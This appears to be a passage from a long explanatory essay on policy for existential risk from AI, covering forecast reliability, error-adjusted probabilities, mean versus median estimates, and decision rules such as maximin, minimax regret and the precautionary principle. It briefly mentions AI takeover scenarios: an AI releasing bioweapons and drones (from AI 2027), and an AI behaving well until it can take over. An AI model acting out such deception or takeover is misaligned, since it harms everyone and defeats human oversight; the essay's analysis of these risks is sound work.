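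They would set the budget by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, then add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. They think an average of $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion in total, would be enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

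Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to commit to this limit in private as well as in public. Otherwise, voters may suspect that longtermists would impose heavier burdens if they gained power, and refuse to support even measures that benefit everyone.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting the compromise, because the most effective precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending has diminishing returns. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research lowers the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

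This is plausible if the risk from AI is around 1 in 100 per decade, as Shulman and Thornley believe. It is much less plausible if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000. Cost-benefit analysis would then support very little spending aimed only at preventing extinction, while a strict longtermist would still want a great deal. Under their compromise, any spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would depend on how much voters chose to give.

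## What if the estimates cannot be trusted?

The spending and delay calculations so far all depend on somebody's estimate of the risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of existential risk from AI is good enough to guide public policy. They published their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by citing a record of similar events, calculating from a theory, or having been right before, but that none of these works for AI.

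### No record and no theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a comparison group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A suitable group is harder to find for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so forecasters estimating whether Greece would leave had to look at failed negotiations, or at countries that had withdrawn from other international agreements. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these is much help in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

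Nobody has seen an asteroid or AI wipe out a civilisation, but the risk from asteroids is easier to estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics, and nobody has equations for those. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much shakier than any assumption in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

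The remaining basis for the estimates is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found them to be speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) points out that many other grave dangers also lack a reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments still have to judge whether a conflict might turn nuclear. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021. They raised it to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good result for an event without a close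 precedent, but it is only one event, and armies have crossed borders many times before. Forecasters may still do badly on events with no precedent at all.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record of ordinary forecasts is almost no evidence of how well someone judges rare events. A forecaster with a long record of success might deserve trust even without a good explanation, but they reply that nobody would believe a forecast of an alien landing just because the forecaster was good at predicting elections.

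Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both somehow know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance and overstates it ten-thousandfold. F is clearly the better forecaster, but it would take an enormous number of forecasts to prove it:

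1. G's habit makes a difference only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens for 1 event in 100.
2. Even on those events, G loses very little. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and on this score G falls behind by about 0.0025 per rare event. Over all events, the gap is 0.000025 per forecast.
3. Luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Averaging N forecasts divides this by √N.
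4. Luck shrinks to the size of the gap only after about 160 million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare an accurate forecaster with one who never gives a probability below 1%. They estimate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴. Under the Brier score, which squares each forecaster's errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, which comes to about a trillion forecasts for a 1% minimum. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers.

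The mathematics is right, but the required number of forecasts is huge mostly because F and G predict different events, so luck affects each separately. If they predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and a little over 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If those events all had true probabilities below 1%, somewhat more than 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who never gives a probability below 10% is also far easier to detect, requiring about 10,000 forecasts by the original formula.

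Simple counting detects gross exaggeration better than either score. If someone correctly gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Counting can therefore catch people who exaggerate the chances of rare events in general. But it is hard to find 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to be relevant. This is the reference class problem again, and the hundred million forecasts add little to the difficulty.

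Smaller AI disasters might offer a partial check on the estimates. The dashboard of AI forecasts described earlier also covers events that kill a thousand people or cause a billion pounds of damage, and Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that we may learn something about larger risks from these. They would be most informative if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, as with asteroids. They would give no warning of an AI that behaved well until it could take over.

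Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of catastrophic risk, and they have been poor. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that forecasting skill carries over to AI. It fits less well with their suspicion that risk estimates are too high, because the experts on the forecasting panel thought faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely.

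Agreement between forecasters can't replace a track record. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so they can be scored without waiting until 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters will stay close to the last published median. The AI models in Kauk's survey agree closely, with the middle 90% of their answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, but they may share the same mistakes.

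### Can a government restrict people on the strength of a guess?

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that would hold even if some of the forecasts happened to be right. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". Unlike someone who bets on the Kentucky Derby, a minister who bans the release of an AI model owes the public an explanation. The minister has to get that explanation from the forecaster, and has nothing better to offer if the forecaster has only a hunch.

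Narayanan and Kapoor also think that numbers make hunches look like measurements. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% estimate as techno-optimist. They would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Experts express a vague fear as a precise percentage, and politicians then take only a vague impression from it.

Hickman replies that words are worse, because people disagree widely about what a phrase such as "almost certainly not" means. Numbers also make it possible to spot contradictions that would go unnoticed if someone just called the risk negligible. Hickman's own example contains one. A sceptic puts the existential risk at around 1 in 1,000,000, but would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a 1 in 1,000 risk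 is already a 1 in 100,000 risk, so the sceptic's overall estimate should be at least ten times higher.

The political argument is strong against bans but much weaker against funding research, which restricts people only by taxing them. It also leaves out the people AI development puts at risk. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone to it because it believes the system is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. As Price points out, doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must argue first, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

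Distrust of the estimates doesn't show that the risk is small, because nobody can know that a risk is negligible if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this. They say only that the forecasts may be vast overestimates, and they don't want governments to do nothing. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is itself a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) likens AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right, but their view implies a fairly low risk, and it needs evidence as much as Hubinger's 10% does.

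Some people think uncertainty is itself a reason to act. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. Forecasters only need to judge whether the chance is at least 1%, which is much easier than estimating it precisely. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000,000 can still reject the argument.

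### When the argument itself may be wrong

Distrust has a more definite effect on very low estimates, which it tends to push up. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a risk calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. To find the overall chance, one also has to consider what happens if the argument is wrong:

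P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, and ¬A means it isn't. P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

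This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the sceptic's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, it would almost certainly be because the sceptic had made a mistake rather than because a one-in-a-million event had occurred.

The result depends heavily on the fallback figure, the risk if the argument is wrong.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Overall risk with a 1% chance of error | Overall risk with a 10% chance of error |
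|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500,000 | about 1 in 92,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A 1% chance of error is not an especially harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

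An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

The same problem arises with particle accelerators, at much lower probabilities. Before an American collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed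 a gap in the argument. The corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that in advance.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. No argument is nearly reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

Errors can go either way, so allowing for them does not generally raise an estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, but note that an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 has far more room to rise than to fall. An estimate of 10% barely changes, falling to 9.9% with the same 1% chance of error and 1% risk if the argument is wrong. Near-certain predictions of catastrophe also fall. If someone argues that catastrophe is 99% likely, and there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% risk if it is, the overall risk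 is about 80%.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everyday actions. No argument can completely prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the sceptic's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers in the example above is still about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the sceptic's figure.

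A sceptic can lower the figure again with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 1 time in 10,000, and the overall risk falls to about 1 in 500,000. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider worked this way. One argument was that any black holes it made would evaporate. Another was that if such black holes didn't evaporate, they would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. Someone might argue that companies will have time to fix dangerous systems and that governments will have time to regulate them, but both arguments fail if progress is very fast.

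Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply. No model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case, so both of the new numbers are guesses. Putting them into a formula doesn't make them evidence, but it does show how confident a sceptic has to be. Anyone who accepts that the risk would be 1% if their argument were wrong, and still wants an overall figure below 1 in 500,000, needs an argument with less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. Few arguments about future technology are that reliable. The correction also applies only to the output of a particular argument. Many forecasters have already allowed for their own mistakes, so adjusting their estimates again would count the same doubt twice.

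By Shulman and Thornley's method, a $10 billion programme can't pay for itself even by eliminating a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but it would break even if it removed about 15% of a risk of 1 in 10,000. That is possible in principle, but nearly all of the larger risk comes from cases in which the sceptic has misunderstood AI, so the programme would have to reduce dangers that the sceptic's argument had missed.

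### Reasons to shrink an alarming estimate

People usually demand more evidence for stranger claims. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker's heading for the scenario is "Really? Really?" Pinker adds that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at both one in five and one in three.

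Probability theory supports some of this scepticism, because an unlikely claim can remain improbable even after impressive evidence appears for it. If a claim starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false, its chance rises only to about 1%. A detailed story is also less likely than a vague one, but the total risk covers every way AI might kill people, including ways nobody has described.

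Scepticism based on a lack of precedent has a bad recent record on AI progress. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present case. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests this may be why they keep underestimating AI, though some experts attribute the underestimates to one large mistake that affects many questions at once. Either way, a lack of precedent is weaker evidence about AI than about most subjects. It is still some evidence against forecasts of extinction, because killing everyone is very different from solving a mathematical problem.

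The people who give estimates may also be unusually worried. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to signal membership in the AI safety community. Forecasting enthusiasts overlap heavily with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about existential risk. Selection could also work in the other direction if the most worried people refuse to work for AI companies. Selection is a reason to trust a group's average estimate less, but it doesn't show how far off the average is or refute anyone's arguments.

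Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability suffers an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who slightly overestimates its probability loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an unsure forecaster should report a figure near the top of their range.

The highest estimate in a group deserves particular suspicion, even if nobody is biased. Suppose the true risk is 1% and ten forecasters independently give estimates, each equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. There is a 98% chance that at least one of them says 10%, so a newspaper that always reports the highest figure will nearly always exaggerate the risk tenfold. Governments that plan around the highest credible estimate have the same problem. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the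 one who most overestimated the prize's value. The lowest estimate is just as likely to be too low, so a sceptic who quotes only that one will tend to understate the risk. Sometimes the person with the highest estimate does know more than the others, as the *Challenger* engineers did, so officials should look at the reasons for an estimate before they discount it.

### Mean and median

Shrinking an alarming estimate may still leave a substantial risk. Suppose a minister hears one adviser put the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%. The minister is 95% sure that the lower figure is right. The median is then 0.1%, because the minister thinks the risk is more likely than not to be that low. The mean weights each figure by the chance that it is right:

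0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 1.3%

The mean is the right figure for calculating expected value. Out of 1,000 hypothetical worlds whose ministers are in this position, about 950 face a 0.1% risk, and roughly one of those has a catastrophe. The other 50 face a 25% risk, and 12 or 13 of those have one. The total of about 13 catastrophes matches the mean, whereas using the median would give only one.

The median and the mean can lead to different policies. If AI's only benefit is faster growth, Jones's model rules out a year's delay at the median risk of 0.1%. At the mean of 1.3%, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed around a seventh of the risk, so a minister who went by the mean would have to ask how much a year of safety research could achieve.

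*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues for looking at the spread of possible risks as well as the mean. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that might lead from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe, such as whether safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones and whether people could contain an AI that misbehaved. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The author then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step in each world. The risk was below 3% in about half of the worlds and at least 50% in about one in twenty.

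Low results are common because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. If four of the six steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is only about 1% even if the sixth is certain. The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary mean does. For risks of 10% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

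The essay makes a useful point about how uneven the danger may be, but 1.6% is the wrong number for a cost-benefit analysis. Because the author picked the answers independently, the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results should still be close to 18.7%. Even if we probably live in a low-risk world, the overall chance of catastrophe can be high, because most of it comes from the minority of worlds where the risk is very high. The author concedes that a pessimist could read the results this way. The imaginary worlds also come from differences of opinion among 42 people, who may all be wrong about the same step.

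The median often summarises a survey better than the mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 100%, the mean is 1.1%, and that one person accounts for nine-tenths of it. Using the mean treats this person as just as likely to be right as each of the others. But using the median ignores how extreme the dissenting answer is, which could be disastrous if the dissenter is right. With either measure, an official still needs to examine the dissenter's reasons and decide how much weight they deserve.

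Forecasters may also not all be reporting the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that scoring rules reward people for giving the mean of their range, while a person's "true belief", as most of us use the term, may be closer to the median. Two people with exactly the minister's beliefs could therefore answer 0.1% and 1.3%.

When estimates differ widely, it is valuable to find out which one is right. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends spending more on research into this, especially into whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests asking which assumptions matter and what evidence would change the assessment, even when nobody can give a precise probability.

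Until such evidence is available, the mean depends on a weight that nobody can measure. If the minister gives the 25% estimate a 1% chance of being right instead of 5%, the mean falls to about 0.35%. With a 20% chance, it rises to about 5%. The median is 0.1% in every case. Two ministers with the same evidence and advice could reasonably choose different weights.

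## How can one decide without agreed probabilities?

Two ministers who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on a policy. Economists have proposed several rules for deciding under deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to calculate them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses the extreme case, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving any of them a probability.

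Leaving a danger out of the analysis because its probability is unknown means, in practice, treating that probability as zero. As Farber notes in *Uncertainty* (2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because nobody could quantify the risk.

### Three policies and three possible worlds

Suppose a government can regulate AI lightly, require every powerful model to pass safety tests before release, or halt further development. It does not know whether advanced AI is safe, risky but manageable, or catastrophic by default, meaning it will cause a disaster unless someone prevents it. The payoffs below are illustrative. A score of 100 represents the full benefits of safe AI, and zero represents a world in which AI stays as it is today.

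| Policy | AI is safe | AI is risky but manageable | AI is catastrophic by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 30 | −1,000 |
| Mandatory testing | 90 | 60 | −80 |
| Halt | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Tests cause a small loss if AI turns out to be safe. If AI is catastrophic by default, tests reveal the danger only after some serious accidents. Enforcing a halt causes a loss of 10, and these numbers are for a halt that works.

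In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) recommend first discarding any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This eliminates none of the policies here, because each is the best in one column. They think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best way.

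Expected value is a useful baseline. Let p be the chance that AI is catastrophic by default, and suppose that otherwise it is four times as likely to be safe as to be risky but manageable. The expected values are then

Light rules: 86 − 1,086p

Mandatory testing: 84 − 164p

Halt: −10

Light rules are best if the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.2%, testing is best between 0.2% and 57%, and a halt is best above 57%. So a government should require testing if it puts the risk at 1 in 100, but only light rules if it puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

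### Where the rules disagree

The next table scores the same policies under four rules for people who won't settle on a value of p. The last column shows expected value at p = 0.1%. Lower regret is better.

| Policy | Worst case | Largest regret | Half best case, half worst | Lowest expected value, if p is 0.1% to 25% | Expected value, if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | −1,000 | 990 | −450 | −185.5 | 84.9 |
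| Mandatory testing | −80 | 70 | 5 | 43 | 83.8 |
| Halt | −10 | 110 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best policy | Halt | Testing | Testing | Testing | Light rules |

Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. This leads to a halt in AI development, even if everyone agrees that the chance of catastrophe is one in a trillion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes such decisions as often too conservative.

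Minimax regret compares each policy with what the government would have done if it had known the truth:

regret = best payoff available in that world − payoff of the chosen policy

A halt has a regret of 110 if AI turns out to be safe, because light rules would have brought 100 instead of −10. Testing never has a regret above 70, so it is the best choice under minimax regret. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

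Maximin and minimax regret differ most clearly when a planner can split the decision. Suppose drug A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and drug B between 30% and 90%. Maximin gives everyone drug A, because its worst case is better. Minimax regret takes into account that B could beat A by up to 50 percentage points, while A could beat B by up to 30. By Manski's formula, it gives drug B to 50/(50 + 30) of the patients, or 62.5%, and drug A to the rest. Governments can spread research money across approaches to AI safety in this way, but they can't easily spread the risk of a catastrophe, since one dangerous system could threaten everybody.

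An awkward flaw of minimax regret is that adding a losing option can change which of the other options wins. Suppose someone proposes moving all advanced AI work into a single state laboratory, which would score −100 if AI is safe or manageable and 60 if it is catastrophic by default. This policy's largest regret is 200, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score if AI is catastrophic from −10 to 60, which raises testing's largest regret to 140. The government would then switch from testing to a halt, whose largest regret is 110.

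The Hurwicz criterion, one of five standard rules in a University of Maryland guide to decisions, scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. With equal weights, testing is best. Light rules become best if the worst case gets less than about 1% of the weight, and a halt becomes best if the worst case gets more than about 59%. The weight describes how cautious the decision-maker is, not how likely the worst case is. The middle column does not affect the result.

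### A range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, describe a rule for people who can narrow the probabilities down to a range. For each policy, they work out the expected value under every probability in the range and keep the lowest. They then choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. If C is the set of credible probabilities, the score of a policy is

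score = the minimum, over all p in C, of the policy's expected value

If the range runs from 0.1% to 25%, like the two advisers' estimates in the previous section, testing scores 43 and is clearly best. The rule becomes ordinary expected value if the range shrinks to a single number, and maximin if it widens to include every possible set of probabilities for the three worlds.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions chooses as if following this rule. The most distinctive is aversion to uncertainty, which means that someone who likes two gambles equally must like a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture works as a hedge.

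Of the four decision rules, only this one still depends on the estimated size of the risk, and it depends only on the highest credible estimate. The best policy is a halt if that estimate rises above 57%, and light rules if it falls below 0.2%. Changing the lowest estimate from 0.1% to 0.0001% makes no difference, so an optimist can influence the decision only by persuading people that the highest estimate isn't credible.

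A stricter test is whether one policy is better under every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a choice objectively rational, and calls a choice based on each policy's lowest expected value subjectively rational. If everyone agrees that p is between 1% and 25%, testing beats both alternatives throughout that range, so the government doesn't need to settle on a single probability. If some advisers say 0.1%, testing no longer meets the stricter standard, because light rules are slightly better at that probability.

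The results of all these rules depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. If testing's score in the last column were below −120 instead of −80, minimax regret would also favour a halt. For a harm as large as extinction, the choice depends heavily on whether tests would catch the danger.

### Weak and strong precaution

Lawmakers usually discuss these questions in terms of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection. The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it would allow either testing or a halt in the payoff table.

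The strong form of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof. As Sunstein (2003) describes it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, people who create a potential risk must show that it is acceptable, and the government must regulate them even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Under a rule of this kind in the UN's World Charter for Nature, activities should not go ahead unless people fully understand their potential harmful effects. Applying such a rule to AI could halt its development, since no developer fully understands how a large model will behave.

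Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle and proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. He gives three grounds for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And some dangers have no known probabilities, so ordinary calculation isn't enough.

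The principle is still far from a general licence to plan for the worst. Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea" for most regulation, but finds it attractive in four situations:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that avoiding them may still be worthwhile in expected value.
3. Very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
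4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support the precaution, so maximin adds little. Maximin could change the decision in the other two, which are also where Sunstein worries most about giving up very large gains.

Sunstein's conditions for the case without probabilities come from the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. Rawls thought that maximin makes most sense when probabilities are unavailable, when people care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and when the other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept. Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators and illustrated the reasoning with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the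 odds, you should take the second.

We can apply the conditions to the payoff table one step at a time. Moving from light rules to testing improves the worst case from −1,000 to −80 and gives up at most 10 points, so it fits Rawls's description well. Moving from testing to a halt improves the worst case by another 70 points but gives up 100 if AI is safe, and few people would say they care little about losing that much. The same reasoning can therefore support mandatory tests without supporting a halt, unless tests would do little to prevent the worst case.

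### The argument from international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The paper starts with treaties that apply precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food as well as the environment, and concludes that precaution has become a general principle of law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea connected precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which applies when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

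Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, partly because human rights bodies can already hear complaints about it. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. Human rights law doesn't bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to control companies whose activities endanger people, including people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the danger and create a system to license and supervise AI.

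A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, but they think it would be logical for AI because developers know the most about their systems.

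The case that states are allowed to take precautions is stronger than the case that they are required to. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A government that restricted AI could use the same argument against a trade complaint, even if most researchers thought the risk was low.

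The legal argument gives limited guidance on how strict the rules should be. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, and the Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures, so a state could plausibly meet its duty with mandatory tests. They also emphasise that experts generally agree the risk is not zero, but a nonzero risk can't be enough to create a duty, because almost nothing has a risk of exactly zero. Plausible indications of harm are a better test, but once a danger meets that test, the duty seems to be much the same whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

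### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even people who use probabilities can end up favoring extreme precaution if enormous disasters are not much rarer than large ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and that a disaster ten times as deadly is always five times less likely. Disasters that kill 1,000 people then add 10 expected deaths, those that kill 10,000 add 20, those that kill 100,000 add 40, and so on without limit. If each tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster 100 times less likely instead, these figures would be 10, 1 and 0.1, and the total would never go much above 11. Economists say that a risk has a fat tail when the probability falls slowly as the harm grows.

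In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, thinking of climate change, proved what became known as the dismal theorem. In many economic models, including Jones's with γ at 2, satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that when people have to infer the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, their forecast has a fat tail, even if the outcomes themselves follow a bell curve. The expected loss is then infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything now to have slightly more in the worst futures. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

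The calculation needs some upper limit on the loss, such as a value for the survival of civilisation. Weitzman argued that the answer depends heavily on this limit and that nobody knows how to set it. He did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on the climate.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and the loss has no upper limit. Yet people accept small chances of death every day for modest benefits. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that once the loss has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more. The theorem would also require nearly unlimited spending on every other fat-tailed danger, which is impossible.

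If only people alive today count, an AI disaster can kill at most about eight billion, so the expected toll is finite, but the tail can still dominate it. If the largest disaster in the fat-tailed example killed a billion people, its probability would be only about 1 in 1.6 million, yet it would account for half of all expected deaths. Much of the case for precaution would then depend on the outcome people know least about.

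### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that risks exist on every side of a decision. *The Paralyzing Principle* argues that consistent precaution would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, many Europeans wanted strict rules on genetically modified crops because the crops might do harm, but such rules could also deprive very poor people of cheap food. A strong precautionary principle seems to forbid both the crops and the rules.

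Halting AI has a worst case too, but the payoff table left it out by giving a halt the same score in every column. Suppose we add a fourth possible world, in which a pandemic arrives that only advanced AI could have stopped. If a halt scores −500 there and the other policies score above zero, maximin leads to testing instead. Someone could then add a fifth world, in which testing slows the democracies down and a dictator builds superintelligence first. If testing scores −2,000 there and the other policies lose nothing, maximin leads back to a halt. Anyone can therefore get the answer they want from maximin by adding a suitable world.

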